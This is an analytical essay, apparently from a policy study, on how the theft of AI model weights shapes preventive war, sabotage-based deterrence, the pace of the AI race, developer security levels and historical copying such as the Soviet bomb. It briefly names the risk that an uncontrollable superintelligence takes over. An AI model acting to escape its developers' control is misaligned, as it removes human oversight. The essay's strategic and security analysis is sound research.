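States that would have almost no time to respond to a theft may act before it happens. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, call a war preventive if it aims to stop a long-term shift in power, and preemptive if it aims to forestall an attack that seems imminent. A state may have a motive for preventive war if it expects a rival to steal the leading AI model, or if it expects the model's owner to pull too far ahead.

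### Why a rising state cannot buy peace with promises

War destroys things, so two states that can foresee its result should both prefer a settlement. But a state that is about to become stronger can offer its rival a generous share now and demand most of it back once it is stronger. Nobody can make it keep its word, so the rival may fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

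Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled two states that repeatedly divide a territory. The share each state holds in one round determines its chance of winning a war in the next. In every round one state demands a division, and the other accepts it or fights. Fearon found that the states never fight if the chance of winning changes smoothly with territory. The demanding state asks for a slice just small enough that its rival would rather lose it than go to war, then asks for another in the next round.

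For example, suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. A war harms the conceding state as much as losing two rounds' use of the whole territory, and both states value the next round 90 per cent as much as this one. The conceding state then gives up 2 per cent of the territory per round. If territory had no effect on military strength, it would give up 20 per cent at once. The state is more stubborn because it knows each concession will weaken it, but it still concedes. If extra territory improves the odds of winning only a little, the states eventually settle at a roughly equal division, but if it improves them a lot, the weaker state shrinks almost to nothing.

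Bargaining can fail when a small concession would sharply change the odds of winning a war. In Fearon's example, a river runs halfway between two capitals, and a state that loses its own bank is sure to be overrun. If one state is strong enough to prefer war to the existing border, its rival would have to concede territory to keep the peace. But any concession would let the stronger state's army across the river, so the rival fights instead.

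A can renegotiate as a competitor gains strength gradually, whether by learning from A's publications or by distilling A's model. If the competitor copies the weights instead, it gains that strength all at once, before A can renegotiate.

### How large the shift has to be

In Fearon's version any jump can cause a war, provided that one side is dissatisfied and both are patient enough, because the cost of war is a fixed amount that matters less and less over a long future. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumed instead that war permanently destroys a fraction d of whatever the states are fighting over. If a state's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, its patient rival attacks first when

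Δ × (1 − d) > d, which means Δ > d / (1 − d).

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100 units a year, and a war would reduce its value to 80. A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning today, but a new AI model will raise this to 90 per cent.

If B fights now, it can expect 40 per cent of 80, or 32 units a year. If it waits, A will be able to get 72 by fighting and will accept nothing less, which leaves B at most 28. B therefore attacks. A would rather promise B 35 units a year for ever, since it would keep 65 and can expect only 48 from a war now, but B knows that A would break the promise once it had the model. If the model raised A's chance of winning only to 80 per cent, B could keep up to 36 units by waiting and would not attack. B attacks only if the model would raise A's chance by more than 25 percentage points, or 20/80.

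Powell showed that an advantage from striking first has a similar effect, because a state that bargains instead of attacking gives that advantage to its rival. At the same cost of war, peace fails if striking first rather than second improves a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare. Copying a leading AI model could shift power much faster than economic growth does, if AI makes up a large part of a state's power.

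### Coalitions that attack early

Fearon and Powell studied two states, while Niou and Ordeshook's 1987 paper on preventive war covers more than two and extends their own static model to two periods. Actors invest part of their resources for later growth, so the division of resources can change between periods without conquest. Niou and Ordeshook concluded that coalitions as well as single powers can start preventive wars, and that war is only one of several responses to a threatening future.

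Suppose A, B and C hold 45, 30 and 25 units, and their investments will bring them to 70, 35 and 30. A will then be predominant, with 70 of 135 units, so B and C have a reason to attack together now, while they can defeat A by 55 to 45. Now suppose they hold 60, 25 and 15 units, and B and C are about to grow to 35 and 30 while A does not grow. In this case A alone has a reason to attack, because it can absorb B and C now, but their combined 65 units will soon exceed its 60.

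In the first case, A can prevent the war by immediately giving B 2.5 units. If everyone's growth is unaffected, the second-period division becomes (67.5, 37.5, 30), and A holds exactly half. B does not have to trust A, because the transfer happens before A grows. B and C could also prevent the war by investing enough to have 5 more units between them in the second period.

Theft is another possible response. If B copies 5 units from A after A has grown, the division becomes (70, 40, 30), and A again holds exactly half. B and C can then let A grow without attacking it, if they are confident that B will get the copy before A uses its new strength against them.

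### When a leader would attack the likely thief

In the two-state example, suppose A already has the new model and B does not, so A has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war. If B steals the model, A's chance falls back to 60 per cent. If A attacks now, it can expect 72 units a year. If A waits and the theft fails, B can expect 8 units from fighting, so A can keep up to 92. If the theft succeeds, B can expect 32 and A can keep up to 68. A therefore attacks only if it thinks the probability of a successful theft is above five in six.

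A can avoid this choice by protecting its network. The protection does not have to be very good, because A has no reason to go to war if the probability of theft is below five in six.

But protection costs money every year, and Powell describes a second route to war that starts from such costs. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. In the example, war becomes the cheaper option for A only if perfect protection costs more than 20 of the 100 units every year. Security against theft is unlikely to cost a fifth of everything two great powers dispute.

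The limit on copying also weakens the leader's case for preventive war. If power is a single quantity and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined power, a thief that catches up completely has an even chance. Its chance can therefore rise by at most 50 percentage points, and by less if it already had some chance of winning. Powell's threshold for preventive war reaches 50 points when war destroys a third of what is at stake. If war would destroy more than that, no theft of this kind can justify a preventive war between two states, though a large enough seizure still could.

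A thief is more dangerous if it has more compute than its victim. In the earlier example, where A, B and C have 4, 10 and 3 units of compute, stealing A's model raises B's power from 15 to 50, while A's stays at 20. If A and B fight alone, the theft raises B's chance of winning from 43 to 71 per cent, and A would attack beforehand if war destroyed less than 22 per cent of what was at stake. If the theft only made B as powerful as A, that threshold would fall to 7 per cent.

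### Striking the thief's data centres

Since stolen weights are useless without chips, A could also attack B's data centres instead of trying to conquer B.

In the same example, A and C together have 26 units of power and A's model has a quality of 5, so A would have to destroy at least 4.8 of B's 10 units of compute to keep B from outweighing them both after the theft. But until B steals A's model, it has to run its own, which has a quality of 1.5. Its remaining 5.2 units of compute would give it 7.8 units of power, and C has 6, so A would be predominant with 20. C therefore has good reason to oppose the strike, even though the theft would threaten it too.

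A can reassure C by giving it the model before striking B. The gift raises C's power from 6 to 15 and gives C a reason to tolerate the strike, which now needs to destroy only 3 units of B's compute. Without a theft, B would then have 10.5 units of power, and A would not be predominant. With a theft, B would have 35, which A and C together could just match.

### When the chance to steal keeps a laggard from attacking

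Before A finishes its model, B has a 40 per cent chance of winning and expects that to fall to 10. Without the possibility of theft, B attacks because it can get 32 units by fighting and at most 28 by waiting. If B can copy the model as soon as it is finished, its chance of winning stays at 40 per cent and it can keep up to 52 units by waiting. A one-in-six chance of copying the model this quickly raises the expected value of waiting to 32, so B prefers to wait if the chance is any higher.

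This works only if B gets the copy before A can use the model in a war. If A could attack before then, it could secure 72 units however likely B was to steal the model later. Waiting would again leave B with at most 28, so B would fight now. Armies are slow to put a new model to use, so a capable thief will often be fast enough. A leader that kept its model secret while preparing to use it would have more time.

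With these numbers, a leader attacks if theft is more than 83 per cent likely, and a laggard attacks if immediate theft is less than 17 per cent likely. Between these thresholds, the prospect of theft doesn't give either side enough reason to go to war. The calming effect therefore looks stronger when war is fairly costly.

The opposite holds when war does little damage. If fighting destroyed only 5 per cent of what was at stake, a leader would attack at any probability of theft above 18 per cent, and a laggard would attack at any probability below 82 per cent. At a 50 per cent probability of theft, war would have to destroy at least 13 per cent of what was at stake to remove both sides' motives to attack.

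The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a war between them could destroy far more than it would protect. Preventive war over a stolen model is therefore unlikely as long as their leaders understand how destructive it would be. A limited strike or a covert cyberattack may be tempting because it seems to risk much less. But the attacker also gains less, because these attacks, unlike war in Powell's model, do not settle a rivalry for good.

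### What a threatened bystander would attack

In the division (40, 29, 20, 11), D becomes inessential if C copies 20 units from A. D can foresee this, and before the theft it is still useful to A as an ally, because together they hold 51 of the 100 units. They could attack C and split its 20 units equally, leaving (50, 29, 0, 21). D would then be safe, because it would be one of three actors, none with more than half.

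C can save itself by ceding 10 units to A, which brings A to exactly half. This also gives D some protection. At (50, 29, 10, 11), C must copy more than 22 units from A to make D inessential, compared with just over 2 before. But C is now 40 units behind A, so it can still copy that much. A has also lost its reason to fight C, so D cannot count on another chance.

D could instead sabotage A to remove what C wants to steal, but this would usually be a mistake. If A fell from 40 units to anything above 20 and below 38, the three larger actors would be so close in strength that D would be inessential even without a theft. D's safety depends on A's lead, so D does better to act against C or help A protect its network.

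### Stealing compared with sabotaging

A laggard with access to the leader's network can copy the model or damage it. In the division (60, 25, 15), B can end A's predominance by destroying 20 of A's units, which leaves (40, 25, 15), or by copying 20, which leaves (60, 45, 15). A holds exactly half of the total in both cases. Destroying a unit therefore reduces the leader's margin over the other two combined by as much as copying one.

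The options differ for C because B is still only 10 units ahead of C after sabotage, but 30 ahead after the theft. Sabotage also lacks the natural limit on copying, because a saboteur can push its victim far below the saboteur's own level. If B cut A to less than 10 units, B would be predominant.

B could also copy all 35 units of A's lead and then destroy A's version, leaving A with an old model worth 25 units in all. The division would be (25, 60, 15), and B would be predominant, exactly as if it had seized the 35 units. This would threaten everybody, whereas copying alone would leave A safe. A developer can guard against it by keeping copies of its weights offline and in several places, so that one intrusion is less likely to destroy them all.

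### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals can deter one another from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Any state that tried to dominate the others with AI would expect them to sabotage its project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threatened sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper's ladder of escalation puts stealing weights on the same rung as covert sabotage.

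Sabotage and theft may be equally provocative, but they deter differently because sabotage takes away what the leader built, while theft leaves the leader with a working model and a rival that is now its equal. A state that expects to steal the model also has a reason to let the leader finish it, which makes its threat of sabotage less believable.

Theft also addresses only one of the fears behind MAIM. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives two reasons for a state to want to stop a rival: a small lead could grow quickly into military dominance once AI automates AI research, and a superintelligence that its developers cannot control might take over. A state worried about dominance can copy the rival's model and restore the balance, but a state worried about loss of control would have to stop the original, because running a second copy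 would not reduce that danger.

Deterrence by sabotage also limits how secure AI developers can be. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats this kind of regime as a possible default, developers need security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to spy on their projects and sabotage them. A state that can sabotage a network can probably also steal from it. If A secures its network, B may lose its chance to steal a copy of the weights, its view of A's progress and its least violent means of stopping A, all at the same time.

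Critics doubt that states could observe each other's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this would be harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Theft makes it harder still, because a state can acquire a leading model without a training run that rivals could notice.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises further objections. MAIM can work only if every relevant actor believes in it, and some may not. The regime would probably be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving. It could also lead to nuclear escalation, though the paper grants that an AI race raises that risk too.

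Others would rather make a breakthrough less threatening. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Powell's condition supports this approach, because B would have no reason to attack if its defences kept A's new model from raising A's chance of winning above 80 per cent. Better defences would also reduce what A loses when somebody steals the model.

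Sarah Kreps, by contrast, argues in Perry World House's collection of commissioned papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that faster AGI development could improve strategic stability. In Powell's model, speed is dangerous if it gives one state a large advantage before the other can respond, so Kreps's argument is more persuasive when rivals advance together.

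### Games in which states can sabotage or steal

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but in the basic game's equilibrium, each sabotages the other. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

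Baliga and Sjöström point out that repetition does not help if the loser of a war is eliminated, because there is then no next round in which to punish anyone. Otherwise, patient players can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who defects.

A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates how theft might change this equilibrium. Two states each have a model worth 10 units, and the models have different strengths. Sabotage destroys 6 units of the rival model's value, while theft adds 4 units to the thief's own model. A state can do only one of them, because sabotage reveals the intrusion. Each state's payoff is the value of its own model minus half the value of its rival's, minus 1 unit if it carries out either action. The table shows the payoff to the state choosing the row.

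| | Rival refrains | Rival sabotages | Rival steals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 5 | −1 | 3 |
| Sabotage | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Steal | 8 | 2 | 6 |

Without theft, the game is a prisoner's dilemma like Root's. Each state does better by sabotaging whatever its rival does, so both end with 1 unit instead of the 5 they would have under mutual restraint. With theft available, stealing is the best choice whatever the rival does, and each state ends with 6. Mutual theft is better than mutual restraint here because copying adds to the total, while sabotage reduces it.

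This result depends on how much the states care about relative power. If each state subtracted more than two thirds of its rival's value instead of half, sabotage would again be the better choice. A state that fears its rival's model more than it wants one of its own will therefore try to destroy the rival's model. Some governments may keep both options open. The think tank CNAS (2026) advises the United States to prepare to steal AGI technology if China develops it first, and to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing it.

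If states could stop theft but not sabotage, they would return to the worse equilibrium, with 1 unit each. Better protection of weights could have this effect if it left power supplies, chip deliveries and data centres open to sabotage.

Root finds that shared dangers, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to more actors, could create conditions for cooperation. In the game with theft, a moderate danger would not be enough. If the added risk from each theft lowered the thief's payoff by more than 1 unit, for instance because terrorists might obtain the extra copy, the states would switch from stealing to sabotage. They would refrain from both only if the added risk lowered their payoffs by more than 3 units for theft and more than 2 for sabotage, perhaps because of retaliation.

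## Whether the risk of theft slows or speeds the race

A state that expects thieves to copy its next AI model has less reason to pay for building it. The risk of theft might therefore slow the race to build more powerful AI, so better security might speed it up.

*Hot Take*, a short post on an effective altruism forum, compares two extremes to argue that better security against theft speeds the race. If anyone could easily steal any model, nobody would train one for profit or military advantage, and AGI would arrive only if some rich group paid for it as philanthropy. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be huge. The real world lies between these extremes, and each improvement in security moves it towards the second.

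### What a lead is worth if rivals can copy it

Suppose that a leading model costs a state 60 units to build. The lead is worth 100 units if nobody steals the model, but only a fifth of that if somebody does. If p is the probability of theft, the state can expect

100 × (1 − p) + 20 × p = 100 − 80p.

The state expects more than 60 units only if p, the chance of theft, is below one half. It therefore builds the model when the chance of theft is 30 per cent and it expects 76 units, but not when the chance is 70 per cent and it expects 44.

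The threshold depends heavily on what the owner keeps after a theft. If the lead were still worth 60 units after a theft, building the model would never be a net loss, however likely theft was.

This calculation leaves out the fear of falling behind. Suppose a state that does not build loses 50 units because its rival takes the lead, but only 10 if it steals the rival's model. If theft has the same probability p in both directions, the expected payoff is 40 − 80p from building and −50 + 40p from not building. The state therefore builds whenever p is below 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when the fear of falling behind is left out.

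A rival's better security can also push a state into the race. If the rival's network becomes impenetrable, the state can no longer count on stealing the rival's model. It will then build its own, even if that model is certain to be stolen, because it would lose 40 units by building and 50 by not building.

Investment also changes the balance among three actors. In Niou and Ordeshook's two-period model, investments can double by the second period. Suppose that A, B and C hold 40, 30 and 30 units, and that A invests 20 units, which double. A then has 60 units out of 120, exactly half, so nobody can threaten it. If B copies A's gain of 20 units, the three hold 60, 50 and 30, and A's share falls to 43 per cent. B and C can then make demands, and A may have to cede 20 units to B, which would return A to its original 40.

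A is still better off for having invested. Under the original division, it would have lost 20 of its 40 units to the same threat. Because B copied the gain rather than seizing it, A loses the security the investment would have provided but keeps the extra units.

Reliable theft could even lead A to invest more. Without theft, A can safely invest only 20 units. If it invested 21, it would end up with 61 out of 121 and be predominant, so B and C would have reason to attack before the investment paid off. If everyone is sure that B will copy the whole gain in time, A can invest all 40 of its units without alarming B or C. The division would become (80, 70, 30), with A holding 44 per cent.

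### Theft in a model of the race to AGI

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. A country accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff W, and the other receives a smaller payoff L from adopting the technology later. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of winning, but if only one accelerates, the slower country wins with a probability x of less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries’ payoffs fall by c, which stands for the harm from accidents, misuse and conflict.

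A country that accelerates while its rival does not raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth

(0.5 − x) × (W − L).

If this is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If it is less than c, the game is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

Abraham and colleagues do not include theft in their model, though they name a second-mover advantage as a possible extension. Theft would narrow the gap between W and L, because the winner would lose its exclusive position and the loser would get the technology sooner. If W is 100, L is 20, x is 0.3 and c is 10, accelerating alone is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16 units without theft. This exceeds c, so both countries race. If theft has probability p and would leave each country with 60 units, the expected gap is 80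 × (1 − p), and accelerating alone is worth 16 × (1 − p). This is less than c when p exceeds 37.5 per cent.

Even then, the countries may keep racing. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will incur the cost c whatever it does, so it gains by accelerating too, as long as winning is better than losing. Going slowly would be the best choice regardless of what the rival does only if the second mover did better than the first, for example because a thief saves the cost of development.

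The game also assumes that both countries see the risks and rewards in the same way. How much the risk of theft slows a race depends on how likely leaders think theft is, so a government that overrates its own security will race as if nobody could steal from it.

In a second version of the game, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both collect returns from ordinary progress. If the chance of AGI is 10 per cent per round and nobody can steal, restraint is stable only if it brings a country at least 0.67 units more per round than accelerating alone would. With a 50 per cent chance of theft, restraint is stable even if it brings up to 0.22 units less. The possibility of theft therefore makes restraint only slightly easier to sustain, and a modest commercial reward for speed would be enough to restart the race.

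The most a state could hope to gain from racing is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that it could dominate the world. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would give a state such power over a rival one step behind. The leader may need to be many steps ahead, and a rival that can steal weights can avoid falling that far behind if it has the skill to run and improve them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect rivals to resort to sabotage, and they point out that advancing the frontier may be harder than catching up with it.

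If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leading state might pull far ahead before anyone could react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such speed would also make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would have the advantage.

The paper summarises its case in a table of payoffs. At first, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. The dangers of a race lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. Theft and the other obstacles to a decisive lead lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. The paper concludes that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy (the best choice whatever the rival does).

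That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because racing is still never worse than restraint under the new payoffs. If the rival holds back, both choices yield 3. If the rival races, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 0. A country that sees even a small chance of its rival racing should therefore still race. But the possibility of theft also helps a country that holds back while its rival races, because that country can steal the result. If this raised its payoff from 0 to anything above 1, restraint would be at least as good as racing in both cases. The argument from theft may therefore depend more on how much theft helps the country that falls behind than on how much it reduces the winner's payoff.

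### How theft can speed up the race

A developer that expects to lose its lead soon has a reason to hurry. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead and is considering three months of safety tests before it uses a new model. The tests take up a quarter of its lead if its weights are secure, but half if it expects them to be stolen after six months.

Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that security has to come first. American developers often say they need a lead over China, and such a lead could give them time to develop dangerous AI slowly and safely. If China stole an automated AI researcher, the developers would lose that lead and the time it gave them for safety. Harjas concludes that the United States should not let its companies develop more advanced AI until they can keep out state hackers.

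*Hot Take* and Harjas agree that a state gains little from racing ahead with poor security. They disagree about what a leader would do with a lead that is secure against theft. A leader that wants to dominate others would race harder for such a lead, while one that mainly fears accidents could use it to slow down. The effect of better security on the speed of the race therefore depends on what the leader wants.

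The expectation that someone will steal the next model makes that model less attractive to build, but the theft of the current model can intensify the race for the next one. Suppose, with the payoffs used above, that a country is so far ahead that it would win 90 per cent of the time at a baseline pace and 97 per cent if it accelerated. Accelerating is worth only 0.07 × 80 = 5.6 units, less than the cost of 10, so the country can take its time and be careful. If a rival steals its current model and draws level, accelerating is worth 16 units again and the country speeds up.

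Theft also gives a powerful model to another owner, who may be less careful than the original one. The new owner did not run the original tests, may have removed the safeguards, and may be in a hurry because its copy is becoming outdated. A slower race with more theft can therefore be more dangerous than a faster race without it. In the numerical example, two secure countries that race can each expect 50 units. If theft has a 50 per cent chance and persuades both to go slowly, each can expect 60 units minus half the harm the extra copy would do to it. If the full harm is more than 20 units, both would have been better off racing with secure networks.

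*Hot Take* concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse. But it adds that companies with obviously poor security may realise that others will misuse a dangerous model, and decide not to create it.

The same post acknowledges that if theft destroyed the value of a lead, nobody should have been willing to invest in AGI while security was so weak, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. Part of the explanation may be that companies earn money from customers before a theft, and often after it, since a thief without enough chips cannot take many customers away. Companies that expect to keep most of their income have no reason to stop building AGI.

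Companies also bear only part of the damage from theft, as Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. If the public never learns of a break-in, the company may go unharmed even though its users and national security suffer. A government might decide that a model is not worth building if a rival state is likely to steal it, but the company that builds the model may hardly count that loss. The risk of theft therefore does little to slow a race that companies run. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can turn such a race into a race to the bottom.

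### How secure the leading developers are

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels according to which attackers a developer could probably keep out. These levels are the usual measure of how secure model weights are.

| Security level | Attackers that the developer can probably keep out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who attack when they see an opportunity |
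| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies when the target is a top priority |

The scale is based on a catalogue of 38 ways to attack a developer. RAND has since published a similar scale for algorithmic secrets, with 44 attacks. It considers these secrets harder to protect than weights because they are spread among more people and systems.

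Level 5 is very demanding. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for data centres, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume attackers with state resources and expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. Current best practice among leading developers falls short of Level 5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the report, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. Other estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, and the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI,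 put most of them between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Harjas mentions that the cybersecurity start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts.

On these estimates, a criminal gang would struggle to steal the best models, but a determined state would probably succeed. The United States and China have kept racing despite this risk, which suggests that fear of theft has a small effect compared with the profits, the fear of falling behind and the hope that nobody will steal the model in time. The theoretical argument could still be right, because the companies might be investing even more if their weights were safe.

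Developers could be more secure than they are, but security slows them down. Brundage explains that restricting access to weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute, and that dividing up information means fewer people can spot a mistake. The leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that took every precaution when its competitors did not could fall behind or lose researchers to them. Each company therefore adds protection gradually and stops well short of what would keep out a state.

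Brundage nevertheless thinks that weights, unlike most algorithmic secrets, can be protected. Someone can memorize an algorithmic secret and pass it on in a sentence or two. Weights are enormous files, and few people need direct access to them, since customers and most researchers only need the model's answers. A developer can therefore limit how fast data leaves its servers. Copying two terabytes of weights takes hours at one gigabit per second but about six months at one megabit per second. The slower rate is still enough to send roughly 20,000 words of text per second. A company with many millions of users would need more capacity than that, and would also have to inspect outgoing data.

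### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, decided to give up some speed for security. It postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purpose was to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No security incident prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

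Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The first calculation in this section can be used to judge whether such a delay is worthwhile. Suppose that a lead's value is proportional to its length, that theft destroys four fifths of that value, and that the chance of theft is 50 per cent. If the lead is 12 months, a six-week delay makes up for the lost time if it cuts the chance of theft to 40 per cent. If the lead is six months, the delay has to cut the chance to about 28 per cent. If the lead is only three months, six weeks is nearly half of it, and even perfect security would not make up for the loss.

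The delay could therefore be worthwhile for the United States in its race with China, but it looks like a bad choice for Anthropic in its race with its nearest American competitor, which is the problem that Brundage describes. The company may have had other reasons, since it wanted time for alignment as well as security and hopes that other developers will follow its example. Nolan (2026) also reports, in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, that the company's shares rose on the news.

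Readers of StanislavKrym's post offered two other interpretations. One wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining a generation of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another suggested that American companies had made distillation much harder for Chinese developers, who were starting to fall behind, and that the Americans therefore felt safer about slowing down. If the second reader is right, protection against copying made restraint easier, as Harjas's argument would predict. Neither reader had inside information, and one company's decision is not enough to show whether the risk of theft slows or speeds the race.

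A law could remove the competitive penalty by making every developer wait. According to Johnson, Amodei suggested slowing AI development either by limiting the compute that companies use for AI research or by blocking the training and release of new models until their developers have suitable safeguards. Amodei prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Under such a rule, companies would have to improve their security to stay in the race. But the rule would not bind Chinese developers, so American companies would still lose time against them.

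### Whether strong security concentrates power

Better security also has a political drawback if it leaves one group in sole possession of the most powerful AI. *Against racing to AGI* lists as one catastrophic risk of AI that a small group could use a perfectly obedient AGI to take over the world. Impenetrable security would protect that group from everyone else. From this point of view, espionage is useful because it makes a monopoly harder to keep.

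But theft spreads power very unevenly. At level 3, only capable states can steal the weights, so one or two great powers gain and no one else does. In the four-actor example, C's theft from A made D inessential, although D had been safe while A was well ahead. A foreign government's copy also doesn't protect citizens from their own government, which can still use the original against them. A country with most of the compute remains predominant even if every rival has its best model.

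The dispute is sharpest over proposals to merge the leading Western developers into a single project. Supporters expect a merged project to be easier to defend because it would have one network and one set of software to check. Suppose that three companies have equally good models and that a rival state has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into each in a given year. If the chances are independent, the state has a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one of the models. A merged project would therefore reduce the risk unless the state's chance of breaking into it were at least 49 per cent, about two and a half times the chance for each company.

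Opponents reply that a government wanting to beat China might give the merged project far more money and staff than the three companies had between them, and every additional employee or building is another way in for attackers. They add that China might take a national project more seriously and attack sooner, before good security was in place. Supporters can answer that an earlier theft would yield a weaker model, though this helps less if the thieves stay in the network and wait for a better one.

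The two sides also disagree about whom better security would discourage. It would make theft harder for everyone, including China. But China is more skilled than most thieves and has more to gain, so it is likely to be the last to give up. A merger might therefore keep the weights from criminals and smaller states but do much less to keep them from China, the rival that matters most to the balance of power.

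A merger would end the commercial race among the companies that joined it and remove their main reason for neglecting security. But it could intensify the race between states, because a rival that sees a well-protected national project can no longer count on stealing the result. In the example with the fear of falling behind, a state in that position builds its own model even if thieves are certain to steal it.

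Companies do not need to merge to secure their weights. Several could each reach level 4 or 5, especially if governments paid for shared research and published designs that all of them could use, as Brundage recommends. This would keep foreign thieves out without giving one organisation a domestic monopoly. Developers can also let outsiders use a model without handing over its weights, which spreads many of its benefits, but they can withdraw that access at any time.

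Brundage's distinction between weights and secrets reduces both fears about strong security. If developers secure their weights but their research methods still leak, a rival with enough compute and skilled staff can build a comparable model later. The leader would have a longer lead than under today's security, and more reason to race for it, but could not expect a permanent monopoly.

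## What past and present cases of copying show

Most of the examples so far assume that copying requires no resources and that the victim keeps everything it had. Many also assume that the thief becomes stronger at once. States and companies have copied each other's technology for centuries, and this history only partly supports these assumptions.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave a courier for Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki two months later. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, more than four years after the theft. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without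 any American secrets.

The programme spent much of those four years finding uranium and building the plants that turned it into plutonium. Stolen documents could speed up this work but not replace it. In 1945 Soviet forces seized about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, and Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, later recalled that this had saved about a year. One seizure of raw material may therefore have saved nearly as much time as all the copied secrets.

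The stolen bomb design did not make the Soviet Union as strong as the United States, either. In 1950 the Soviet Union had about five nuclear weapons and the United States had about 300. The supply of plutonium and enriched uranium limited the value of the design, much as compute limits the value of stolen weights.

The United States had little chance to respond before the test. The CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, and Fuchs did not confess until January 1950.

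Alliances survived the end of the American nuclear monopoly. The United States, Canada and ten European countries had signed the North Atlantic Treaty four months before the first Soviet nuclear test, and the Soviet Union and China signed a treaty of their own in February 1950. In the abstract models, a theft that ends A's predominance lets C bargain with both sides. Western European governments instead moved closer to the United States, partly because the Soviet army was nearby and the American one was an ocean away. The static model does not predict this because it leaves out geography.

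Alliances loosened long after the theft, once the Soviet Union had built enough weapons and missiles to threaten American cities. French leaders came to doubt that the United States would risk its own cities to defend theirs. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966.

### East Germany's industrial spies

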